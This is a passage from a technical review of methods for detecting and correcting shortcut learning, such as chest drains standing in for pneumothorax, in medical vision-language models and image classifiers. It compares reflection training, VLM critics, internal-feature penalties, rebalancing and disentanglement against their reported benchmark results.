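Most of the improvement in accuracy over Qwen2.5-VL can therefore be achieved without MedCausalX's verification step. MedCausalX leads MedVLM-R1 by 2.1 points, about twice the standard deviation between cross-validation runs. The drop in hallucinations is much larger, but it isn't evidence of fewer shortcuts. For example, a model might see a drain in the image and infer from it that the patient has a collapsed lung. If the patient does have one, the model has used a shortcut without hallucinating anything.

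MedCausalX's lead in accuracy also depends on its training settings. It averaged 73.0% when rewarded only for accuracy, 75.5% when reinforcement learning came before training on the preference pairs, and 77.0% with a similarity threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7. All three are below MedVLM-R1's 79.1%, and it is unclear whether the competing models were tuned as carefully.

Lin and colleagues measured what each component contributes by removing one at a time and having the model write reports on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. BLEU-1 measures how many words a report shares with the radiologist's.

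| Version | BLEU-1 | Region accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.18 | 81.12 | 55.71 |
| Without the reflective tokens | 29.93 | 51.20 | 38.46 |
| Without CRMed | 26.47 | 41.20 | 26.55 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 26.96 | 63.50 | 38.09 |
| Base model plus supervised training only | 32.45 | 58.30 | 38.62 |

Removing the tokens that start the analysis and the check hurt performance a lot, which supports the idea that reflection helps. Removing CRMed hurt it more on all three measures. CRMed provides boxes and correct reasoning as well as the flawed chains, so this comparison can't separate the value of the annotation from the value of the corrections.

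The last two rows both seem to describe a model with supervised training and no later stages, yet one scores 5.5 points higher on BLEU-1 and the other scores 5.2 points higher on region accuracy. If two versions of the same model can differ this much, the exact sizes of the other effects are uncertain too.

Radiologists also rated MedCausalX's locations and descriptions higher than those of two other models. But none of the experiments removes a known cue at test time. To show that the model corrects shortcuts, the researchers could have edited drains out of X-rays, or compared patients with and without drains, and measured whether the check made the answers depend less on the drains.

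### Learning to recover without learning the mistake

Training a model to reproduce whole sequences that contain mistakes risks teaching it to make those mistakes. Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) designed VRRL, the method in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, to avoid this.

The experiments used tables, charts and mazes instead of medical images. In the first task, a VLM has to point to an item, such as a column heading, in a picture of a table. After each attempt, a program marks the chosen position with a red dot and returns a close-up. The model isn't told whether it was right, but it can see where the dot is and either try again or stop. In the mazes, the program draws the path the model proposes. The model therefore sees its earlier answer in a new image and can check that as well as its own words.

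VRRL starts with supervised examples of wrong attempts and their corrections, and leaves the first wrong attempt out of the loss. Reinforcement learning then adds three things:

- **Random masking.** For a response with $T$ turns, the method picks a turn $k$ at random and updates the model only on turns $k$ to $T$.
- **Restarts from failures.** The method stores attempts that ended in a wrong answer and later has the model continue from just before the end.
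- **Partial credit.** A response that ends with a wrong answer still earns something if its revisions moved closer to the target.

The masking keeps turn $t$ of a $T$-turn response in the update with probability $t/T$, whether the turn was right or wrong. In a three-turn response, the first turn counts a third of the time and the last always counts. This reduces the effect of early mistakes on training but doesn't remove it.

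Tang and colleagues trained the models on small tables and small mazes. The out-of-distribution tests used larger tables, questions about cells inside the table, bar charts, scatter plots and larger mazes.

| Task and model | Reinforcement learning, single answer | Reinforcement learning, revisions allowed | VRRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables and charts, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.1% | 40.0% | 45.7% |
| Tables and charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.2% | 73.2% | 78.4% |
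| Mazes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 39.2% |
| Mazes, Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.0% | 36.0% | 52.2% |

On small tables like those in training, all of these models scored above 96%, so an in-distribution test would have missed most of the difference between them. Prompting without training did not help on the unfamiliar tables and charts, where the untrained 3B model's average fell from 6.0% to 4.5% when the researchers asked it to reflect. Even on the small tables, it often just repeated its earlier attempt.

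In the mazes, VRRL's gain came from the revisions, which raised OOD accuracy by 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 23.0 points for Qwen3-VL-4B. Without them, the two models would have scored about 25.6% and 29.2%, lower than the models trained to give a single answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models stopped revising, even though they had learned to do so in the supervised stage.

The evidence from tables and charts is more mixed. With the restarts alone, the 3B model also stopped revising, but it still averaged 42.6% on the out-of-distribution tests, 12.5 points more than the ordinary single-answer model and only 3.1 points less than full VRRL. The model therefore got most of the improvement on this task without reflecting when it answered.

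VRRL needs a program that can draw the model's answer. Training also requires a known correct answer to compare with the model's. A program could draw a proposed lung edge on an X-ray, but many diagnoses have no single position to mark. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't readily extend to open-ended questions about real-world images.

### Learning from failed diagnoses

Medical models can get similar visual feedback from tools. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to zoom in on an image, draw boxes and points on it, rotate it, measure distances and search the web. To create training examples, larger models explored many possible sequences of steps for each question. Sequences that reached the right answer became demonstrations, and some of those that failed became lessons in correction:

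1. A teacher model receives the failed sequence and the correct answer. It explains which observation or inference was unreliable and proposes another step, such as examining a different region.
2. A program carries out that step.
3. The teacher writes the corrected reasoning, based on the actual result. If the evidence is still too weak, the example records this.

The failed sequence appears in the model's context, but the model doesn't learn to write it, so MIRA carries less risk of teaching the mistake than random masking does. However, the teacher has the right answer when it writes the reflection, which the model won't have for a new patient. The examples show what a good correction looks like, but they may not teach the model to detect when one is needed.

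Wang and colleagues also use reinforcement learning with a consistency reward, but design it more cautiously than in MedCausalX:

$$R=R_{\text{result}}\,(1+0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}})+0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{result}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.5, however coherent the reasoning, while a right answer in the correct format earns at least 1.5.

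Another component, the reflection memory, is a short list of diagnostic principles. After failures on at least four different cases, a language model looks for shared mistakes and proposes changes to the list, so the memory draws on several patients rather than a single X-ray. The researchers accept a change only if it improves the model's average reward on separate validation cases. The model receives the principles before it starts on a case, so they serve more to prevent mistakes than to review its reasoning afterwards.

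The researchers measured average accuracy on nine medical benchmarks as they added each component.

| Training | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without tools | 57.29% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 57.50% | +0.21 |
| Successful tool-use demonstrations instead | 60.01% | +2.51 |
| Plus corrections of failed sequences | 60.53% | +0.52 |
| Plus clearer reasons for each tool call | 62.12% | +1.59 |
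| Plus reinforcement learning for accuracy and format | 62.58% | +0.46 |
| Plus the consistency reward | 62.69% | +0.11 |
| Plus the reflection memory | 64.73% | +2.04 |

The fourth row comes closest to isolating the effect of learning from corrections, because the model already had the successful demonstrations. The average gain is only half a point. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points on one benchmark of visible lesions but fell by 6.3 on another, MedLesionMCQ. With changes this large in both directions, the average gain could easily be due to chance.

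The reflection memory added more, although its benefit may come partly from having useful advice in the prompt. The consistency reward added almost nothing here, whereas in MedCausalX, accuracy was 8.2 points higher with a consistency reward than with a reward for accuracy alone. The two systems differ in many ways, but the contrast is another reason to be cautious about the 8.2-point difference.

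Some of what MIRA learned doesn't require tools. It averaged 61.35% with its tools switched off, keeping more than half of its improvement over Qwen3-VL-8B. Giving Qwen3-VL-8B the tools without training lowered its average to 53.04%.

RefleXNet is a useful comparison because it learns from its errors but doesn't reflect when it writes a report. Mei, Mao and colleagues, in *RefleXNet*, first trained a model to write chest X-ray reports. In the stage they call self-reflection, the model writes a report, and a separate program extracts 14 types of finding from it and from the radiologist's report. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the two reports disagree about finding $i$ and 0 if they agree, and let $\ell_i$ be the usual loss for predicting that finding. When there is at least one disagreement, the extra loss is

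$$L_{\text{label}}=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Only the findings that were wrong in the model's report contribute to this loss. The program and the radiologist's report identify the errors, so the model never has to detect them itself.

On MIMIC-CXR, this stage raised the F1 score for the 14 findings from 0.505 to 0.570. F1 combines precision, the share of reported findings that are real, with sensitivity. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because the version without "self-reflection" had three fewer training passes.

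The average does not show the trade-off for pneumothorax, where precision rose from 9.9% to 38.6% but sensitivity fell from 60.3% to 30.1%. Mei and colleagues call the new balance more clinically reliable. The model raises far fewer false alarms, but it also misses about 70% of collapsed lungs instead of 40%. Mei and colleagues did not check whether drains had caused the false alarms, or whether the cases the model still finds are mainly those with a drain.

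### Resisting a misleading opinion

Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, studied a cue in the text prompt, the user's opinion. In their benchmark, Med-CP, a user gives a preferred answer to a question about a medical image, says how confident they are and offers some evidence. The preferred answer can be right or wrong.

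Wrong opinions from a clinician lowered the accuracy of every model tested. When the opinions came with supporting evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 64.2% and MedGemma-4B's from 83.1% to 64.3%. Prompts that encouraged reasoning didn't solve the problem. When MedGemma-4B first had to describe the image and explain the clinician's opinion, its accuracy with a wrong opinion was only 52.1%. Explaining the opinion may have increased its influence on the model's answer.

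Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned three versions of MedGemma-4B. The first learned from questions and correct answers alone. The second was trained on questions that also included the users' opinions, some right and some wrong. The third, the reflection version, was trained with the same opinions and also learned to write reasoning that interprets the image, assesses the opinion and compares the two before answering. GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it generated this reasoning for training. The researchers balanced right and wrong opinions so that the model couldn't succeed by always rejecting them, which remains a possible explanation for the SpuriVerse results.

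The familiar test images below come from the same four datasets as the training images, and the unfamiliar ones come from five others. "Misleading" means that the user gave a wrong opinion with evidence.

| Fine-tuning | Familiar, no opinion | Familiar, misleading | Unfamiliar, no opinion | Unfamiliar, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.62% | 44.75% | 72.07% | 52.01% |
| Answers only | 99.56% | 91.18% | 64.33% | 44.05% |
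| Opinions and answers | 80.11% | 76.28% | 66.43% | 50.75% |
| Opinions, reflection and answers | 90.55% | 91.25% | 81.83% | 63.84% |

On familiar images with a misleading opinion, training with reflection was no better than training on answers alone. On unfamiliar images, the model trained with reflection was the only version that improved on the original model. It also scored 13.1 points higher than the version trained without reflection on the same kind of questions and opinions, which makes this some of the best evidence for trained reflection on medical images.

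However, the reflection version was only slightly more resistant than the original model to misleading opinions on unfamiliar images. Misleading opinions lowered its score on these images by 18.0 points, compared with 20.1 for the original model and 15.7 for the version trained on opinions without reflection. Its higher score with misleading opinions came mainly from answering better in general. On the kinds of images it had trained on, misleading opinions no longer lowered its average score.

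BioMediTech, one of the five unfamiliar datasets, accounts for most of the average improvement. Accuracy on BioMediTech rose from 10.4% to 55.2% with misleading opinions, while average accuracy on the other four datasets rose by only 3.6 points, from 62.4% to 66.0%.

The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of reflection from that of the extra annotation. The reflection version learned from GPT-4o's descriptions of the images, which the other versions never received. Training another version on these descriptions, without the passages that assess the opinion, would show whether that assessment matters. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still need to review both GPT-4o's reasoning and the users' supporting evidence, which another medical VLM wrote.

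### Medical datasets outside the training set

Lin and colleagues tested MedCausalX on three datasets it had not trained on: EndoVis-VQA, Skin-VQA and OVQA, which they describe as an ophthalmology dataset. It averaged 57.4%, against 49.2% for the next best model, InternVL-2, and 49.1% for MedVLM-R1. This lead of about eight points is much larger than its lead on the benchmarks it had trained on.

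The datasets were new to the model, but it had seen some of the image types in CRMed, which includes small shares of endoscopy images (3.2%), magnified skin images (2.1%) and photographs of the back of the eye (1.1%). InternVL-2 is a general model trained without these medical annotations. The comparison doesn't include a version of MedCausalX without the verification step, so the better result could come from reflection, the wider range of annotated images, or both.

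RefleXNet's results on outside data do include a version without the "self-reflection" stage. On IU-Xray, a collection of chest X-rays, adding this stage raised the overlap with the findings in radiologists' reports from 0.312 to 0.325 but lowered another measure of clinical similarity from 0.590 to 0.585. The benefit was small, and the extra training may again account for some of it.

Wang and colleagues ran no dedicated out-of-distribution test, but five of their nine benchmarks are not among the four public datasets that supplied MIRA's training questions. MIRA outscored Qwen3-VL-8B by an average of 8.6 points on these five and 5.9 points on the other four. Much of the 8.6-point average came from the two lesion benchmarks, where MIRA gained more than 14 points each. The training data also included images the researchers had collected from the internet and may have contained similar cases,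 since ordinary fine-tuning without tools or reflection had already raised the two lesion scores by 9.7 and 6.1 points.

The remaining three benchmarks are more informative because ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average there, from 55.7% to 49.7%, much as training on answers alone had made MedGemma-4B worse on unfamiliar images. Training on successful tool-use demonstrations gave 53.9%, and adding corrections of failed sequences gave 55.1%, still slightly below the original model. The complete system reached 60.4%, of which the reflection memory contributed 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues caution that the memory may not generalise to rare diseases or unfamiliar imaging styles.

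## Corrections from a separate critic or a changed training objective

If a model has learned to associate chest drains with pneumothorax, that association can affect both its diagnosis and its own check of that diagnosis. A separate critic may not have learned the same association. Developers can instead change the training data or objective so that relying on the drain no longer reduces the model's error.

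### What a critic needs

A critic needs some information about what the model used to reach its answer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that screens job applications. Anyone can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but finding out whether the model's score depends on it requires examining the model's computation. Likewise, a critic that receives only an X-ray and a diagnosis can point out the drain but can't tell whether the diagnosis depended on it. The GPT-4o judge that helped train MedCausalX had this problem because it assessed only the model's written steps.

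A critic also needs its own standard of evidence. A radiologist develops one through training and practice, but a VLM critic gets its standard from its training data and may have learned the same shortcut if that data includes the same public X-rays. Its task is still easier than diagnosis. To reject a highlighted tube as evidence of a collapsed lung, the critic has to recognise the tube and know what it is for, but it doesn't have to find the edge of the lung.

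### From a class description to a retrained classifier

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a large VLM to correct small image classifiers. Their method, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, has six steps:

1. A person writes a short description of how to recognise each class, such as a malignant skin lesion.
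2. The researchers select the training images on which the classifier is most certain. Shortcuts tend to be easier to learn than real evidence, so these images are more likely to contain the cue.
3. An explanation method gives each pixel a share of the classifier's score, and a clustering algorithm groups the pixels that raised the score into a few regions.
4. A critic, GPT-4o, receives the image, a map of the regions, the correct label and the description of the class. It works out what each region covers and whether that is relevant.
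5. A judge, which can be the same model, turns the critic's text into a yes-or-no verdict on each region.
6. The researchers fine-tune the classifier with a penalty for depending on the rejected regions.

The third step gives the critic its view of what the classifier used. If $\Phi_i$ is the contribution of pixel $i$, the clustering weights each pixel by

$$p_i=\frac{\max(\Phi_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(\Phi_j,0)},$$

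so the regions follow the pixels' influence on the classifier and not the outlines of objects. The last step minimises

$$L=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_{n,i}\left(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$, and $A_{ni}$ is 1 if pixel $i$ lies in a rejected region and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second grows when a small change to the rejected pixels would change the prediction. To keep the classifier from forgetting what it had learned correctly, Koebler and colleagues mix these images with ordinary training images.

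They tested the method on two medical tasks. In 3,600 training images of skin lesions, half of the benign lesions had a coloured bandage beside them, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones did. For the other task, detecting osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, the researchers added hospital tags, an "L" or an "R" at the edge of the image, to 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In both test sets, the cue was equally common in the two classes.

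Worst-group accuracy rose significantly on both tasks, and average accuracy did not fall. The size of the improvement on the knee X-rays depended on the critic. The table gives averages over seven training runs.

| Critic and judge | Rejected regions that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 |

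The middle column covers only the regions that the critic rejected, so it doesn't show how many tags the critic missed. In the last row, the classifier improved even though more than half of GPT-4o-mini's rejections were wrong. A few correct rejections may be enough, or the penalty may help wherever it falls outside the joint. Retraining with randomly rejected regions would show how much of the gain depends on the critic's judgement.

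Koebler and colleagues also compared their method with three existing ones. One of these cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. It raised worst-group accuracy on the knee X-rays more than their method did, but average accuracy fell substantially. The drop is unsurprising because cutting groups this way can discard most of the images. On the skin data, it would keep only 40 of 3,600. It also requires knowing which images contain the cue, whereas the critic works from the class descriptions.

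Eighteen people with a background in data science agreed with the critic's choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases, but neither task required much medical knowledge. On the skin images, the critic marked everything outside the lesion as irrelevant. On the knee X-rays, it could not identify which parts of the joint mattered, so it marked only regions with a tag. A chest drain would be harder because it can cross the edge of the lung, and a penalty on that region would also make the classifier rely less on that edge. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that real and misleading features don't always occupy separate parts of an image.

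### Scoring the internal features of a pneumothorax classifier

Fel and colleagues had their critic examine features inside the network instead of regions of the image. They used CheXpert to build an extreme version of the drain problem, with 576 training X-rays showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 showing neither. A classifier can label all of these images correctly by detecting the drain alone, so training on the labels does not favor using the lung instead. The classifier consisted of a frozen chest X-ray encoder and a linear output layer.

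1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Of its 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best separated the X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without.
2. For each feature, a language-model agent (Claude Opus 5.5) received the five training X-rays that activated it most strongly, with the active areas marked. The agent scored how spurious the feature was from 0 to 10.
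3. The researchers took the features that scored at least 8 and ranked 600 X-rays by how active these features were. They paired high-ranking with low-ranking images of the same diagnosis. The average difference within these pairs is a direction $v$ in the network's internal space that mainly represents the cue.
4. They trained the output layer with a penalty for relying on $v$.

If $z$ is the encoder's output and the classifier's score is $w\cdot z+b$, the simplest version of the penalised loss is

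$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,(w\cdot v)^2.$$

When $w\cdot v$ is zero, moving $z$ along $v$ doesn't change the score. The method leaves the features unchanged, so the encoder still represents the drain, but the output layer learns not to use it.

The researchers tried two prompts. In one, they told the agent that drains were the problem. In the other, they asked about any cue that isn't itself evidence of a pneumothorax, without mentioning drains. With the second prompt, the agent identified several cues without being told what they were. It rejected 38 features, which responded to drains, heart-monitor leads, image borders and printed text that marks portable X-rays, among other things.

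Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the researchers trained the same output layer on balanced data. Several versions that used the agent's scores matched or exceeded 56.0%, usually with up to eight directions instead of one. The penalty therefore removed much of the reliance on the drain. However, the figures are imprecise because the test set had only 25 patients in each group. More importantly, guessing would give about 50%, so a model that matches the balanced classifier still doesn't reliably detect collapsed lungs in every group.

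Fel and colleagues describe the procedure as autonomous, and the agent received no drain labels. But the researchers used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays, and they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on patients whose drain status they knew. A hospital without drain labels could not repeat either step.

The frozen encoder also made the problem easier. In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a whole network to classify birds whose backgrounds, land or water, matched the label in every training image. When they penalised one fixed direction, the network began to represent the background along another. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps tracked this change and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. After they applied a different technique, meant to erase the cue from a layer, a linear classifier could barely detect the cue (AUC 0.59), but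 a more flexible one detected it almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). Developers who correct a model in this way therefore can't rely on the original probe to confirm that the cue is gone.

### Human experts as critics

In the Reveal2Revise framework, people decide which cues are misleading. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version in which software first groups images by the internal features that mattered for the model's answer. An expert then inspects the unusual groups and decides whether each reflects a shortcut or sound reasoning that the model rarely needs.

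Suppose the expert finds a group of skin images with rulers in them. From some images with a ruler and some without, the software computes a direction $h$ that represents rulers, and scores every other image $x$ by

$$s(x)=h^{\top}a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the network's activations. The expert checks the highest-scoring images first and corrects their labels, and the software recomputes $h$. In their experiments, Pahde and colleagues found images with rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

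The developers then correct the model and test it again. For a controlled comparison, Pahde and colleagues added a cue to some training images of one class in each of three datasets: melanoma images got a black circle resembling a microscope's field of view, images of diseased digestive tracts got a timestamp, and chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart got extra brightness. They measured accuracy on test images without the cue, then again after adding it to images of every class. Each cell gives the results for skin, digestive tract and chest, in that order.

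| Correction | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue in all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 / 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.28 / 0.62 / 0.44 |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 0.84 / 0.97 / – | 0.51 / 0.82 / – |
| Penalty on the internal direction | 0.86 / 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.96 / 0.79 |
| Direction removed from every image | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.92 / 0.76 |
| Direction removed only where the cue is detected | 0.87 / 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.92 / 0.76 |

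The penalty on the internal direction worked best. It almost eliminated the effect of brightness, a cue that nobody can mark as a region because it covers the whole image. The same approach might work for the differences in sharpness and contrast that helped networks recognise COVID-19 in COVIDx. The penalty on marked pixels, which Koebler and colleagues also use, can't address such cues and was less effective even for the other two cues.

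Removing the direction requires no retraining, but it lowered accuracy on clean images of the digestive tract from 0.97 to 0.83. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". The timestamp direction evidently overlaps with features the model needs to recognise disease. Removing it only from images that seem to contain a timestamp avoided the drop in accuracy.

Finding the cue is less reliable than removing it. A cue that dominates the training data may not produce an unusual group, and in some analyses the timestamp did not clearly stand out. Experts may also disagree about what to remove. In CheXpert, patients with an enlarged heart have pacemakers more often than healthy patients, and Pahde and colleagues treat the pacemaker as a misleading artefact. But a pacemaker indicates heart disease, so a radiologist might reasonably consider it when judging the size of the heart.

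### Giving rare groups more weight

Developers who already have cue labels can correct the training data directly. The invented training set from earlier had 400 X-rays with a pneumothorax and a drain, 100 with only a pneumothorax, 25 with only a drain and 475 with neither. To make the groups count equally, the developers can give each image in group $g$ the weight

$$w_g=\frac{N}{4n_g},$$

where $N$ is the total number of images and $n_g$ the number in the group. The weights are 0.625, 2.5, 10 and 0.53. Drains are now equally common with and without a pneumothorax, so the drain rule is right only half the time and a network gains nothing by learning it.

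This weighting only works if every group contains some images. In the X-rays that Fel and colleagues used for ordinary training, two of the four groups were empty, so no weighting could have helped. Small groups are also a problem. The 25 X-rays with only a drain now make up a quarter of the total weight, so the network may learn the peculiarities of those individual images.

Drawing images from rare groups more often has much the same effect as weighting them. Müller and Berens call this rebalancing and tested it on CheXpert for detecting pleural effusion. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases. When they reversed this link in the test data, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, while a network trained with rebalancing had an AUC of 0.84.

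### Separating the cue from the disease

Disentanglement methods try to keep information about the cue away from the part of the network that makes the diagnosis. Müller and Berens split the encoder's output into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the cue, and trained a classifier on each. The loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(L_1+L_2)+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2),$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the classification losses and $D$ measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. The network can store the patient's sex in $z_2$, but it pays a penalty if $z_1$ duplicates that information.

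The benchmark compares several measures of dependence, including distance correlation and mutual information. It also includes a task with retinal scans, some of which the researchers filtered to create an artificial cue. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the disease part of the chest X-ray network, where the ideal is 50%.

| Method | Chest X-rays, original test set (AUC) | Chest X-rays, link reversed (AUC) | Retinal scans, link reversed (AUC) | Sex predicted from $z_1$ |
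|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. The results on retinal scans support this, although those for rebalancing varied widely between runs. On the chest X-rays, the combination was only 0.01 better, well within the variation between runs. The combination clearly made sex harder to predict from $z_1$, but the network with rebalancing alone seems to have encoded more about sex without relying on it much.

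*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual-information method to several cues at once. Rebalancing is harder with several cues because a yes-or-no diagnosis and $n$ yes-or-no cues form $2^{n+1}$ groups. In one experiment, both sex and age were linked to pleural effusion in the training data. With both links reversed, accuracy was 70.4% for MIMM-X, 70.3% for rebalancing and 42.6% for an uncorrected network.

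Fay and colleagues judge success by how little performance drops when the links are reversed. By that standard, rebalancing did better in this experiment. Its performance fell by 7.4 points from 77.7%, while that of MIMM-X fell by 15.9 points from 86.3%. MIMM-X did better in an experiment with brain scans, where its performance fell by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.9 for rebalancing. Rebalancing also more than tripled the number of training samples in that experiment, which slowed training. Both methods require developers to name the cues in advance and label them in every training image.

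### Rewarding a model for changing its answer

All these corrections address visual shortcuts. Zafar and colleagues designed CORAL to reduce text-side shortcuts, using the bonus that their follow-up adds to reinforcement learning. For a question $q$ about an image $x$, the reward is

$$r=r_{\text{accuracy}}+0.5\cdot\mathbf 1[a(x,q)\neq a(x^-,q)],$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $x^-$ is a very similar image with a different correct answer. A correct answer that changes with the image earns 1.5, and a correct answer that stays the same earns 1. A model that ignores the image never earns the bonus. To find $x^-$, the researchers searched for the image with the closest CLIP embedding whose recorded answer was different. No one had to label a cue.

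The bonus doesn't depend on whether the second answer is right or on what caused the change. If $x$ shows a drain and $x^-$ doesn't, a model can earn the bonus by relying on the drain. Pairs where both patients have a drain would be more useful, because an answer based on the drain would then stay the same. CLIP similarity may produce some such pairs but doesn't guarantee them.

Some of the pairs may also be wrong, because the search compares the answers recorded for two images, and these may belong to different questions. For example, the answer to "Is there a fracture?" may be "yes" for one X-ray, and the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" may be "no" for another. The answers differ, but the second patient may have a fracture too. The similarities range up to 1.00, so a few pairs may consist of the same image twice. In such cases, the bonus rewards the model for changing an answer it should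 have kept.

Zafar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,778 pairs and tested it on the same 400 questions as before.

| Measure | Before | After CORAL training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with a grey image | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy without an image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy with a shuffled image | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Answers that change with a shuffled image | 48.2% | 30.2% |
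| Wrong with the real image, right with a shuffled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Accuracy with real images rose by almost seven points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 12.5. Accuracy with grey images rose by 7.5 points, however, so much of what the model learned seems to have little to do with the image. The visual reliance score rose from 0.128 to 0.165, but the increase was not statistically significant. The model also changed its answer less often when the image was shuffled, although the bonus was meant to have the opposite effect. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this result is unfavourable.

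They put more weight on the last row, which they interpret as a fall in visual hallucination. The fall is significant, but it is partly because the model changed its answers less. The real image misled the model less often, but the table implies that it also helped less often, since the share of questions the model got right only with that image fell from 26.8% to 22.5%.

Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training images and questions, as Zafar and colleagues acknowledge. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions without the bonus, so the gain in accuracy could come largely from training on data from these benchmarks.

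### Labels, cost and the loss of real evidence

| Correction | What people must supply | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| VLM critic for image regions | A description of each class | Image classifiers |
| Agent that scores internal features | Cue labels for balancing the image pool and choosing settings | One X-ray classifier |
| Reveal2Revise | Expert judgement and labelled examples of the cue | Image and heart-trace (ECG) classifiers |
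| Rebalancing, disentanglement | A cue label for every training image | Image classifiers |
| CORAL | Correct answers | A generative VLM |
| Prompted reflection | An instruction | Generative VLMs |
| Trained reflection | Correct answers, usually with worked corrections | Generative VLMs |

RaVL's correction step fine-tunes a model to ignore a cue that RaVL's search has found. This step has also been tested on VLMs, but only on those that match images with text.

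Prompted reflection takes the least work to set up, but it adds text and delay to every case. The other corrections take more work at the start and, apart from trained reflection, add little or no text or delay when the model is in use. Labelling probably takes the most effort in rebalancing and disentanglement, since someone has to check every training image for drains. A VLM critic avoids most of this work. In the experiments by Koebler and colleagues, it examined 256 knee X-rays and 1,024 skin images.

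Reflection also seems to have an advantage when nobody knows the cue, because a user can ask the model about misleading features in general, though it may name the wrong ones. A separate critic doesn't need a named cue either, and it starts from a measurement of what the classifier used. Rebalancing and disentanglement cannot find an unknown cue, but once developers have identified one, these methods don't depend on any model's ability to explain itself.

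Every correction can remove real evidence along with the shortcut. For rebalancing and disentanglement, the risk is greatest when the cue carries some real information, as age did in the effusion experiment by Brown and colleagues. A critic that rejects everything outside a lesion would also discard any useful sign in the surrounding skin. The lower accuracy on ordinary questions in the SpuriVerse experiment suggests that fine-tuning on misleading examples carries a similar risk. A bad prompt does less lasting harm because the user can withdraw it, while a retrained model may have permanently lost the ability to use the evidence.

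Applying the classifier methods to generative VLMs would take more than additional compute. A pneumothorax classifier deals with one question and four groups, but a VLM answers thousands of questions, and a drain that is misleading for one may be the correct answer to another. The penalty on internal directions is perhaps the easiest to adapt, because it can apply to a single answer while the model can still use the drain in the rest of the report. Fel and colleagues used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's objections, in language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Those models received no images, so it is unclear whether the penalty would also work when the cue reaches the language model through an image encoder.

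## Whether corrections hold on data from elsewhere

Researchers have tested most of these corrections on images much like the training images, changing little except the link between the cue and the answer. A hospital that adopts a corrected model will have different patients, machines, treatment practices and labels.

### Four tests that share a name

The term "out-of-distribution" covers at least four different tests. The examples below are for a pneumothorax model that developers have corrected for chest drains.

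| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken link | How well the corrected cue predicts the answer | X-rays in which drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax |
| New cue | The misleading cue | X-rays in which heart-monitor leads predict the diagnosis |
| New hospital | The hospital or public dataset, and with it many things at once | X-rays from another country |
| New scan | The organ or the kind of scan | CT scans of the abdomen |

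Even a single paper can test on more than one kind of unfamiliar data. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) trains a medical VLM on three question sets and tests it on five others. The paper describes the five as covering types of image unseen in training, but one uses chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and SLAKE, one of the training sets, already contains X-rays. That benchmark is closer to a test on images from a new hospital than to a test on a new type of scan.

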